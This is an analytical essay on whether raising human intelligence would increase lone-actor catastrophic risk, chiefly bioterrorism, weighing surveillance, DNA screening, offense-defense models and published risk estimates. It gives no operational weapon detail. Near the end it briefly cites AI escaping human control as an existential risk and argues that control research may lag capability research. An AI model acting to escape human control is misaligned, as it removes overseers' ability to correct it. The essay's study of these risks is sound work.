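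Bostrom suggests a more restrictive arrangement, in which a few closely monitored companies sell synthesis as a service and laboratories can't buy their own machines. He also recommends background checks for staff in some laboratories. These measures need hardly any new science. He concedes that controls on materials fail completely if the ingredients are already widely available, as in his hypothetical case of a nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery.

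### Detecting an outbreak or release

Speed matters most for an attack with a contagious disease. If infections double every three days, detecting the outbreak two weeks earlier means that about 25 times fewer people have caught the disease when the response begins.

Most surveillance looks for known diseases. A newer method, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in sewage samples or travellers' swabs, so it could reveal a germ that nobody thought to test for. Smarter scientists could help write better algorithms, which would make this method cheaper and more reliable. The larger obstacle is paying people to collect and sequence samples every week in many places, even in years without an outbreak. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the budget of the national wastewater surveillance system from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

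International surveillance also depends on governments' willingness to report outbreaks. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it could not open for signature until they agreed on an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them. Stronger rules on reporting outbreaks came into force for most countries in September 2025. The United States rejected those rules, and it left the organisation in January 2026.

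Detecting a chemical release requires no such network, because victims fall ill within minutes, but identifying the attacker can take much longer. After Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in Matsumoto in 1994, the police suspected an innocent man who had reported the attack and whose wife was in a coma from it. Nine months later the cult attacked the Tokyo subway. Better reasoning might have helped the investigators, but their reluctance to investigate a registered religion also protected the cult.

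### Limiting the harm

In vaccine development, the main constraint can quickly shift from ideas to testing and manufacturing. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of the time between, and more intelligent designers could have saved at most two days on the design.

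That speed was possible only because scientists had spent decades working out how to make such vaccines. A more intelligent generation of researchers might develop the next method sooner, or find ways to run trials faster. This work would still need funding, and in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on vaccines of the same type, worth nearly $500 million.

Greater intelligence could also help the public to respond. Mikael Elinder and colleagues matched the army test scores of more than 700,000 Swedes with their vaccination records, and reported in 2023 that people with higher scores got vaccinated against Covid-19 sooner. The link remained when they compared twins. But almost all of the difference disappeared when the health service sent people pre-booked appointments, so this simple measure achieved much of what a large gain in intelligence might have.

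Across the whole chain of defence, lack of ideas is seldom the main limit today, though it matters in designing screening software, new detection methods and vaccines. A lone attacker may also be limited by other things, such as access to a laboratory, but doesn't have to win a budget or pass a law, and can apply any extra ability directly to the plot.

### Preventive policing

Bostrom thinks none of these measures would be enough against a Type-1 vulnerability, in which some technology makes mass destruction easy for individuals. He argues that governments would then need preventive policing so reliable that almost nobody could carry out an act that nearly everyone opposes.

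Catching half of the plotters would achieve little in such a world. Bostrom similarly thinks that persuading half of the apocalyptic residual to change their minds might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, so ruining civilisation might take one user or many thousands, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude in that range as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). If the range spans three to six orders of magnitude, halving the number would save civilisation in about 5 to 10% of cases.

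Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what near-perfect policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software classifies what the wearer is doing from their hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and hides people's identities unless investigators need them.

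Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. That comes to a little over $1.1 trillion a year for 8.2 billion people. He thinks the system might even save money by preventing ordinary crime. But the $140 is an assumption, and the number of officers needed depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. One false alarm per person per year would mean about 22 million a day. If an officer could review 80 in a shift, clearing them alone would take about 280,000 officers on duty every day.

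Bostrom acknowledges that a despotic government could use the system to crush any rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to punish unpopular beliefs or ways of life. People who knew everything was recorded might become timid and conventional. A government could build the system and leave it switched off until an emergency, but he admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which the next ruler could switch on. Waiting for a threat before building the system may not work either, because building it would take years and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. One possible safeguard is to require several independent bodies to approve each use. He takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

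In their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu argue that liberal democracies may have to accept more surveillance to protect themselves from terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Their argument is more persuasive for temporary, supervised monitoring of dangerous work than for monitoring everyone, because a state that could watch every citizen might itself threaten humanity's future.

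Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. His example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a brilliant astrophysicist sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The suggestion is plausible, since many real attackers describe themselves as avenging an injustice, but a fictional example doesn't show how often this happens.

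Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies so that governments know which lines of research are dangerous before anyone completes them. Unlike most defensive work, this is limited by ideas, so smarter researchers would probably do it better. But a good map would be equally useful to someone looking for a weapon, so its makers might have to keep parts of it secret.

### When both sides become stronger

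Even if attackers and defenders gained equally, attackers' chances of success would often change. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this by modelling the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, and examining how F changes as both grow in proportion.

One of their examples is a computer system with N hidden weaknesses. Attackers and defenders each search for them at random. The defender repairs every weakness it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If one unit of effort finds one weakness, then

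usable weaknesses = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table shows the result for a system with ten weaknesses when both sides make the same effort.

| Weaknesses each side finds | Expected number only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different weaknesses. Beyond the halfway point, it helps the defender, who eventually finds them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions. When both armies are small, the defensive line has gaps that the attacker can break through. If both were much larger, the line would have no gaps, and the defender has the advantage where forces meet on equal terms.

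The pattern arises if four conditions hold:

1. A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
2. With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
3. With less investment, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. A ship can't launch enough interceptors to cover the whole sky, so if both sides keep adding missiles, more of the attacker's get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism to future work.

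Shootings and bombings seem to resemble missile defence, since no police force could guard every crowd. Attacks that require one of a few dangerous materials are closer to the computer example, because regulators could in principle control every supplier. Disease could fit either example. Defenders can't prepare a vaccine for every germ that someone might design, but clean indoor air and good masks protect against many airborne germs, including unknown ones. If the model applies, a modest gain in intelligence could help attackers even if a very large one would eventually help defenders.

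*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) is more pessimistic about biology, which it describes as particularly favourable to attackers. For example, it says that even a very capable AI model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. This is plausible for treatments, but it leaves out air filters and masks, which work without a cure.

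Attackers' ability can matter more than their number. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models cyberattacks and finds that a small change in the relative speed of attack and defence can affect the risk as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks. The effect of ability multiplies across layers of defence. Suppose an attacker has to get past five independent layers, with a one in ten chance at each. One attempt in 100,000 would succeed. If greater ability doubled the chance at every layer, success would become 32 times as likely, while doubling the number of attackers would only double the expected number of successes. Likewise, defenders who halved the chance at every layer would cut successes by a factor of 32. Real layers are unlikely to depend so neatly on ability, and some, such as a locked store of plutonium, hardly depend on it at all.

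Defenders can sometimes choose which side gains. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that pushing the balance towards defence is more useful than asking which side it favours. Bostrom applies the same idea to research in general. His principle of differential technological development is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. A more intelligent population would have more talent to direct in this way, but directing it would still take funding and agreement.

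### Whether regulators would keep up

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons to doubt that defence would gain as much as attack. They concern the regulation of AI research, and he lists them as possible objections to enhancement, not as his settled view. Progress in research often depends on a difficult idea, which cleverer people would find sooner, but progress in regulation depends on legwork. Somebody has to explain the danger to politicians, who need time to absorb it, negotiate with each other and deal with lobbyists and other business. If enhancement speeds up research more than regulation, dangerous work could pass a point at which regulators can no longer contain it. He compares this to tax evasion and pirated films.

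He also distinguishes AI projects that need huge data centres from theoretical work that people can do on ordinary computers. Governments can find a data centre by its demand for chips and electricity, but they would struggle even to define which theoretical work to ban. Lone attackers are more like the theorists, because they are few and need little space. But unlike theoretical work, an attack leaves physical traces, such as purchases and equipment.

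Benson-Tilsen worries that very able people would be harder to oversee, and this concern applies to inspectors too. It is a real concern in a laboratory where only one person understands an experiment, but a small one for gains of 5 points.

Benson-Tilsen's argument about regulation is stronger for lone attackers than it may look, because lawmakers are older than most researchers. Children born from selected embryos could be working in laboratories in their twenties. The average US senator is in their sixties, so the same generation wouldn't be running the Senate for another 35 or 40 years. Until then, most regulators would have gained nothing from embryo selection, though they could hire younger advisers who had.

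## A simple model of the net effect on lone-actor attacks

One formula can combine the effects of greater intelligence on ability, motive and defence:

expected catastrophic attacks per year = P × w × a × u × s

- P is the population.
- w is the share of people who would try to carry out such an attack in a given year.
- a is the share of those people who are able to.
- u is the chance that nobody stops an able person's plot in time.
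- s is the chance that the attack then succeeds.

A catastrophic attack here means one that kills at least 10,000 people. No lone actor has carried out such an attack. More capable attackers would raise *a*, a change in motives would alter *w*, and better defence would lower *u* and *s*.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 million attempts an attack each year, that an attacker needs an IQ above 145, that 10% of able plotters escape the authorities, and that one in ten of the remaining attacks succeeds. In a population of eight billion, 80 people would try each year, and 0.135% of them would have the required IQ. The formula gives 80 × 0.00135 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.001 successful attacks a year, roughly one every 930 years.

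*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a similar formula for terrorism, multiplying the rate of attempts by their chance of success and the severity of the harm. The formula here has no term for severity, so it counts attacks rather than deaths. It would understate the danger if abler attackers also killed more people per attack.

### Breaking even

If everyone gained 15 IQ points, the share of people above 145 would grow about 17-fold. The expected number of attacks would then stay the same only if the product of the other terms fell to about 6% of its old value.

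If better policing alone had to achieve this, the authorities would have to stop 99.4% of able plotters instead of 90%, letting through at most six in every 1,000 instead of 100. If the number of people who would try also fell by a third, the most the crime data suggest, the authorities would have to stop 99.1%. Even if that number halved, they would have to stop 98.8%.

A 5-point gain is much easier to offset. It multiplies the able share by about 2.8, so the authorities would have to stop 96.5% of able plotters.

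Nobody knows whether the authorities stop 90% of such people now, but after a 15-point gain, the share who get through must fall by a factor of 17, whatever that share is now. If the authorities now stop half, for example, they would have to stop 97%.

Defenders could also improve both prevention and response. If police stopped 97.6% of able plotters, and better detection and treatment cut the success rate of the remaining attacks from 10% to 2.4%, the two improvements together would offset the 15-point gain. Each is roughly a fourfold improvement. A 15-point gain seems unlikely to produce both by itself, because a lack of ideas is seldom the main thing limiting defenders.

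### What changes the answer

The table shows how the 15-point case depends on its assumptions. The last column gives the share of able plotters the authorities would have to stop if they now stop 90% and nothing else improves.

| Assumption | Increase in able would-be attackers | Share to stop |
|---|---|---|
| IQ threshold of 145 | 17 times | 99.4% |
| IQ threshold of 130 | 7 times | 98.6% |
| IQ threshold of 115 | 3.2 times | 96.8% |
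| Ability rises gradually around 145 | 4.6 times | 97.8% |
| Would-be attackers average 92.5 | 27 times | 99.6% |
| Would-be attackers average 107.5 | 11 times | 99.1% |
| Skill limits a quarter of the risk | 5 times | 98.0% |
| One person in ten gets the gain | 2.6 times | 96.1% |

A lower threshold makes the gain easier to offset, but it also means there are more able attackers to begin with. A gradual rise in ability is more realistic than a sharp threshold.

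Would-be attackers may not have average intelligence. If they resemble ordinary violent offenders, their average IQ might be about 92.5. Only 0.023% of them would then be above 145, about a sixth of the share in the general population. A 15-point gain would raise that to 0.62%, a 27-fold increase, which is proportionally larger than if their average had started at 100. But far fewer of them would be above 145 after the gain than if they had started at 100. With the other illustrative values unchanged, they would carry out one catastrophic attack every 200 years, rather than one every 55 years. If most would-be attackers are disgruntled scientists, their average is probably above 100, so the proportional increase would be smaller but attacks after the gain would be more frequent.

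If materials are hard to get, the absolute risk is lower, but enhanced intelligence still raises it by the same proportion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that an attacker has to complete every stage of a plot, so even very large help with the knowledge stages may add little to the overall chance of success if the physical stages remain very hard. If only one able plotter in 1,000 could get the materials, the illustrative rate would fall to one attack every 930,000 years, and a 17-fold increase would still leave only one every 55,000 years. But because the increase would still be 17-fold, the authorities would need the same improvement to keep the risk from rising.

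The proportional increase is smaller only if some attackers, such as laboratory insiders, don't depend on the skill that enhancement provides. If only a quarter of the risk rises with skill, as forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute implied, a 17-fold rise in that quarter would make the total risk about five times as large.

If only some people are enhanced, the increase shrinks almost in proportion. If every American IVF baby gained 5 points, the able share of their generation would rise by about 4%, which the authorities could offset by stopping 90.4% of able plotters instead of 90%. This assumes that would-be attackers are no more likely than others to be enhanced, which is reasonable for embryos, who don't choose it, but less so for a drug. If one person in ten took a drug that added 15 points, but half of would-be attackers did, there would be nine times as many able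 attackers, compared with 2.6 times as many if would-be attackers took it at the same rate as everyone else.

### When defences improve

Even if defences eventually offset a gain, attacks are more likely until they do. With the illustrative values, a 15-point gain raises the expected number of attacks from about 0.001 to 0.018 a year. If defences took ten years to catch up, the chance of at least one attack in that decade would be about 17%, compared with 1% without the gain.

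A ten-year delay in improving defences would add about 0.17 attacks, while improving them ten years early would prevent only about 0.01. The delay has 17 times the effect because it would leave defences weak when there are 17 times as many capable attackers.

Defenders would have about 20 years to prepare for the effects of embryo selection, which would arrive gradually as the children grew up. A drug that raised everyone's intelligence within a year would be more dangerous. Police and analysts could take it too, but new laws, vaccines and monitoring networks would still take years to develop.

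### Righetti's model of lone-actor epidemics

The closest published model, in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), estimates the risk that an individual or very small group will deliberately start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. It begins with the number of people who have enough education and money, and estimates how many of them could make a virus and handle practical problems such as avoiding the police. It then multiplies this number by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack leads to an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

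| Group | Number worldwide | Could do the laboratory work | Would try each year, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 0.03 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 0.01 |

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people can carry out such an attack today, and that the chance of a lone-actor epidemic is 0.15% a year, with a plausible range of 0.02% to 1.4%. The 0.15% estimate is close to the illustrative rate of 0.1% by coincidence.

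He then imagines an AI system that enables a further 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work. The number of able people rises 11-fold, to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, to about 1% a year. This is because most of the newly able people come from groups that he assumes are 10 to 30 times less likely to try than biology PhDs. Enhancement would probably have a similar effect, since most of the people it made able would not be specialists.

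This protection depends on why specialists are more likely to try. Righetti says this is partly because people are more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at. If so, enhancement could also make people more willing to try by making them more able, and he doubles the willingness of non-specialists in the AI scenario for this reason. When ability and willingness rise together, their effects multiply. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

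Persistence also affects the number of able attackers, because most people give up. In a survey Righetti used, the typical forecast was that 15% of would-be attackers would keep working for six months and only 5% for a year. If greater intelligence let someone finish a year's work in six months, about three times as many would-be attackers would last long enough to finish, even if nobody became more persistent.

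Eleven experts and skilled forecasters reviewed the model and estimated that the AI scenario would raise the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their estimates were close to Righetti's own, but they had read his reasoning first, which may have influenced them.

A larger survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters covered human-caused epidemics of every kind, including accidents. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of an epidemic that killed 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that the experts' forecasts fell back close to 0.3% when they assumed safeguards, including compulsory screening of DNA orders and restrictions on AI models. The experts expected the safeguards to offset a fivefold increase in risk, the same effect as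 raising the share of plots stopped from 90% to 98%. Only some of this protection would apply to enhanced intelligence, because DNA screening would still help but restrictions on AI models have no equivalent for people.

### Models of human extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made three rough estimates of the chance that biological weapons will cause human extinction.

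One estimate came from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, or about 0.02% a year. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, and nobody had tested their skill at forecasting.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from a published estimate that American research on potential pandemic pathogens had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of accidentally causing a global pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then quadrupled the result to include research in other countries. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause human extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". This gives an extinction risk of between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million a year.

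The last estimate used the death tolls of past attacks. These roughly follow a power law, in which

share of attacks that kill at least n people = n^(−0.5)

By this rule, about 1 attack in 30 kills at least 1,000 people, and 14 in a million kill at least five billion. If there is one attack a year, and a tenth of those largest attacks lead to extinction, the risk of extinction from terrorism is 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for war gives 0.5 in a million.

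The highest of these estimates is more than 10,000 times the lowest. The power law is also a poor guide to attacks far larger than any on record. If more capable attackers changed the exponent from −0.5 to −0.4, the share of attacks that killed at least 1,000 people would double, but the share that killed at least five billion would rise about nine times. There have been too few attacks to measure such a small change in the exponent.

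None of these estimates has a separate term for ability, so none can directly show the effect of enhancement. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that estimates based on history leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced biological weapons.

The physician John Sotos does include ability in his model of how long technological civilisations last. The model multiplies the number of people able to destroy civilisation by each person's chance of doing so in a given year. A civilisation's average lifetime must be less than one divided by that product. If 100,000 people were able and each had a one in ten million chance of acting in a year, the yearly risk would be 1%. The average lifetime would be under 100 years, and half of all such civilisations would be gone within 69 years.

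Sotos used data from PubMed, a medical research database, to estimate how many people biotechnology might give this power. He found that, even with optimistic assumptions about their behaviour, human civilisation's median survival time was only decades to centuries. He suggests that such short survival times could explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when there should be many. If half of all civilisations disappear in each median lifetime, only about one in 10²⁴ will be left after 80 median lifetimes. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had argued that every civilisation destroys itself soon after it develops space travel, when an individual designs a germ that kills everyone.

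In Sotos's model, a 17-fold increase in the number of people able to destroy civilisation would reduce the median survival time in the example from 69 years to four. This follows from the assumptions, but the model has no separate terms for police who stop plots, attacks that fail, or defences that improve after a near miss. It is best read as a warning about what would happen if a single person could destroy civilisation and nobody could stop them.

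### The least-known term

The share of people who would try is the least certain term in the formula. For biology PhDs, Righetti's plausible range is 0.03 to 3 per million a year, a hundredfold difference. The high and low ends of the range differ by a factor of about 18 for the number of able people, and by a factor of four for the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.

His methods for estimating willingness gave widely different results. Over 30 years, the public record contains about two science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, or roughly 0.01 per million graduates a year. He also considered a rate of 0.1 per million, about the rate at which Americans are known to have plotted to kill their president. Experts and forecasters gave answers for science graduates ranging from below 0.01 to 100 per million, and he suspects that some of them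 misunderstood the question.

The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and that attacks have been rare mainly because of technical limits. If so, w is larger than the record suggests and a is very small. We can't tell from the absence of catastrophic attacks whether this is right, because that absence is evidence only about the product of the terms. Even the product is very uncertain. With no such attack in 35 years, we can be about 95% confident that the underlying rate is below one every 12 years, but that limit is almost 80 times the illustrative rate.

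If enhancement leaves w unchanged, w multiplies the number of attacks equally before and after, so we can judge whether the risk would rise or fall without knowing w. The direction depends on how much enhancement changes the other terms, including how far lack of skill holds attackers back and how much defences improve.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes asking experts for a range for each uncertain term, then running a simulation that combines many random draws from those ranges. Suppose experts thought that a 15-point gain would multiply the number of able attackers by between 2 and 17, and that changes in motives and defence would divide the number of successful attacks by between 1 and 10, and were 90% sure of each range. If the two factors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the risk rises in about 74% of draws. If motives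 and defence instead divided the number by between 2 and 20, the risk would rise in only 47% of draws, so a twofold disagreement about defence is enough to change whether the risk is more likely to rise or fall.

Larger laboratory trials could narrow the range for ability. If four separate, difficult steps each depended on reasoning ability as much as growing cells did in Hong and colleagues' trial, a 15-point gain would multiply the chance of completing all four by about 14, close to the 17 in the sharp-threshold case. If intelligence helped with only one step, the chance would roughly double. A trial using harmless materials, with enough participants to measure the effect of intelligence on every step, would show which estimate is closer to the truth.

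The most useful measurement would probably be a count of serious attempts drawn from confidential police and intelligence files, including plots that the authorities never made public. The public record shows about eight American incidents this century involving the poison ricin, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year probably intend to use it, over 30 times as many. The files could improve the estimate of willingness and also show how able the plotters were, how the authorities found them, and whether they failed for lack of skill, materials or persistence. They would still leave out people who considered an attack and told nobody.

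## From lone-actor attacks to existential risk as a whole

Greater intelligence could make lone attackers more dangerous and still make humanity safer overall, if it reduced other dangers by more. It could also increase the overall danger even if lone attackers became less of a threat. In the Slate article, Torres calls enhancement "a mixed bag" as protection against deliberate harm, but a partial solution to catastrophic error.

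### Deliberate harm and mistakes

Torres hopes that more intelligent people would make fewer mistakes, partly because higher IQ is linked to better health. One study suggests that the link exists because accidents and chronic diseases both result from failing to guard against something that hasn't happened yet. Someone who is good at avoiding these problems might also make fewer mistakes in a laboratory. Torres thinks this advantage could matter more as the world becomes more complex.

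Two years earlier, Torres had doubted that intelligence does much to prevent large errors. Humans are the cleverest animals, yet they unintentionally caused climate change and a mass loss of wildlife, and invented many new ways to destroy themselves. Torres called the lack of a strong link between intelligence and avoiding errors the "orthogonality thesis of fallibility".

Both views could be right, because more capable people make fewer mistakes at a given task but also take on more dangerous tasks. If enhancement halved the chance of an accident in each experiment, but faster science tripled the number of dangerous experiments, accidents would rise by 50%. Even professionals make such mistakes, as when staff at a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with deadly H5N1 bird flu. Torres worries about a future in which hundreds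 of millions of hobbyists handle germs at home.

Some deliberate attacks could also become catastrophic by mistake. A government that used nuclear weapons to gain power over its region might misjudge how many it could use without causing a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail worldwide. Better reasoning should help prevent this mistake, because the government wouldn't want that result.

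### Comparing the dangers

To compare these effects, we need to know how large each danger is to begin with. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Likely effect of greater intelligence |
|---|---|---|
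| Natural hazards, such as asteroids | 1 in 10,000 | Lower risk |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Lower risk |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Unclear |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Disputed |
| AI that escapes human control | 1 in 10 | Disputed |

Smarter scientists would probably get better at predicting eruptions and deflecting asteroids. Bostrom calculated that a 1% improvement in the thinking of the world's 10 million scientists would speed up science about as much as adding 100,000 scientists. But there is little natural risk to remove. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that it is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Going by Ord's figures, eliminating all natural hazards would make up for only a 0.3% rise in the risk from engineered pandemics. Torres suggests there may also be natural dangers that only smarter minds could understand, but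 humanity's long survival is evidence that those are unlikely to strike soon either.

Natural pandemics are a similar case. Researchers respond quickly to a new disease. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) shows that roughly 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 were about Covid-19. More capable researchers should respond even better.

The effect on war between states is harder to predict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that advances in game theory, the mathematics of strategy, may make nuclear war less likely. Foresight should also restrain leaders, who usually want their countries to survive. But science has made war far more destructive. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the possibility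 that countries could fight over the use of enhancement, or rush to build AI because a rival was enhancing its people.

For AI, the dispute is over whether cleverer people would learn to control it before they made it too powerful. Benson-Tilsen lists reasons to fear that they wouldn't. Researchers who make AI more capable can try many ideas in parallel and see at once which ones work. Research on controlling a future AI offers fewer experiments with clear results, is harder to divide among many people, and needs more patience and humility. A general gain in intelligence might therefore speed up work on control less than work on capability.

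Whether these other effects outweigh the danger from lone actors depends on how much of the engineered-pandemic risk comes from lone actors. If they account for a hundredth of it, and a 15-point gain in everyone's IQ multiplied that part by 17, as in the sharp-threshold case with no improvement in defence, the century's existential risk would rise by about half a percentage point. Cutting the risk from AI by a twentieth would cancel that rise. If lone actors account for a tenth, the rise would be more than five points, and the risk from AI would have to fall by over half to cancel it.

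### Waiting and transitions

Faster progress affects risks differently depending on whether they grow with time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction between state risks and step risks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. For example, the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely one is to hit. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from a single change, such as building the first superintelligent machine, and doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes.

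Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year until research makes it safe, which will take 100 years at the present pace. One necessary discovery along the way carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. The table shows what happens if research goes twice as fast.

| | Present pace | Twice as fast | Twice as fast, with a riskier discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from the years of waiting | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
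| Risk from the discovery | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| Total risk | 14.0% | 9.6% | 14.2% |

Doubling the pace nearly halves the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* explains why the transition risk stays the same using Bostrom's image of inventions as balls drawn from an urn, which may contain a black ball representing a fatal invention. Drawing the same balls faster doesn't change the chance that one of them is black.

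But haste can make a transition more dangerous, as in the last column. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the risk per year proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. A faster pace also means fewer years, so the total risk of the transition is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed does not affect the risk. If ζ is 2, as in the last column, doubling the speed roughly doubles the risk. This could happen if risky experiments were more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another, perhaps because nobody would have time to learn from the first.

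For state risks, their main result is that faster progress can't make a catastrophe more likely in the long run, even if it raises the risk for now, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. They assume that the world is already on course to become ever safer, since otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed. They also assume that protective measures speed up as much as everything else.

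They illustrate the second condition with safeguards that improve on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology:

risk per year at time t = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

The first factor is the growing danger from technology, and the second is the effect of the safeguards. If k is 0.5, the risks over all future time add up to 2, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−2), or about 14%. If faster research raises k to 1.5, the sum is infinite and humanity is certain to destroy itself. Enhancement could have a milder version of this effect if it sped up science but not lawmaking or vaccine trials.

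Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies will pay more for safety, which makes both conditions easier to meet. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. In a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they accept that permanent stagnation could avoid some transition risks, but not the state risks that already exist.

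Bostrom was warier of speed. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on his book, reports that he thought the state risks before advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk from AI itself.

The danger from lone actors is mostly a state risk. Once a cheap means of mass killing exists, someone might use it in any year until defences catch up. If better defences depend on research, a smarter population could shorten that period. Some evidence suggests that the period would end. Clancy calculates that experts' answers in a 2022 forecasting tournament imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% of humanity will rise to 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 and then fall to 0.13%. He doesn't know how much of that fall the experts attributed to science.

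### The order of inventions

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper, is about the order in which protective and dangerous inventions arrive rather than the speed of science. For example, Nielsen says an effective missile shield changes the danger from long-range missiles if it arrives before many countries have them.

Suppose that a cheap weapon will arrive in 20 years and a defence against it in 30, and that each year in between carries a 1% chance that someone causes a catastrophe.

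| Effect of enhancement | Years without a defence | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.6% |
| Both arrive in half the time | 5 | 4.9% |
| Only the weapon arrives in half the time | 20 | 18.2% |
| Only the defence arrives in half the time | 0 | 0% |

Enhancement alone doesn't determine which of these cases occurs. Unless governments and funders direct the extra talent towards defence, the result depends on which inventions were held back by a lack of good ideas rather than a lack of money or permission.

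In a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence* (2020) explains that he wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way around. He expected cognitive enhancement to speed up both AI development and the work of controlling AI.

The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that nobody can separate useful technologies from harmful ones for long. He thought even military secrecy worked for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years' lead could be very valuable if advanced AI is close. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that defensive technologies will be good enough against every kind of weapon, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that countries may fail to coordinate on what to delay. Both objections are serious,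 but developing a defence first can be worthwhile even if it doesn't cover every danger.

### Whether enhancement would come too late

A child born from an embryo selected today would start work in the late 2040s at the earliest. AI already makes people more capable, though the trials with beginners found much larger gains on written problems than in laboratory work.

Supporters and critics argued about timing in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. One critic wrote that superintelligence would "very clearly" come before strong human enhancement, but softened this to "quite likely" after Benson-Tilsen disagreed. The critic expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence up to a decade after that, but thought strong enhancement would take about 50 years, because scientists would have to watch one cautiously modified generation grow up before attempting more. Benson-Tilsen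 answered that the reproductive technology might be ready within 5 or 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion in funding, though the children would still have to grow up.

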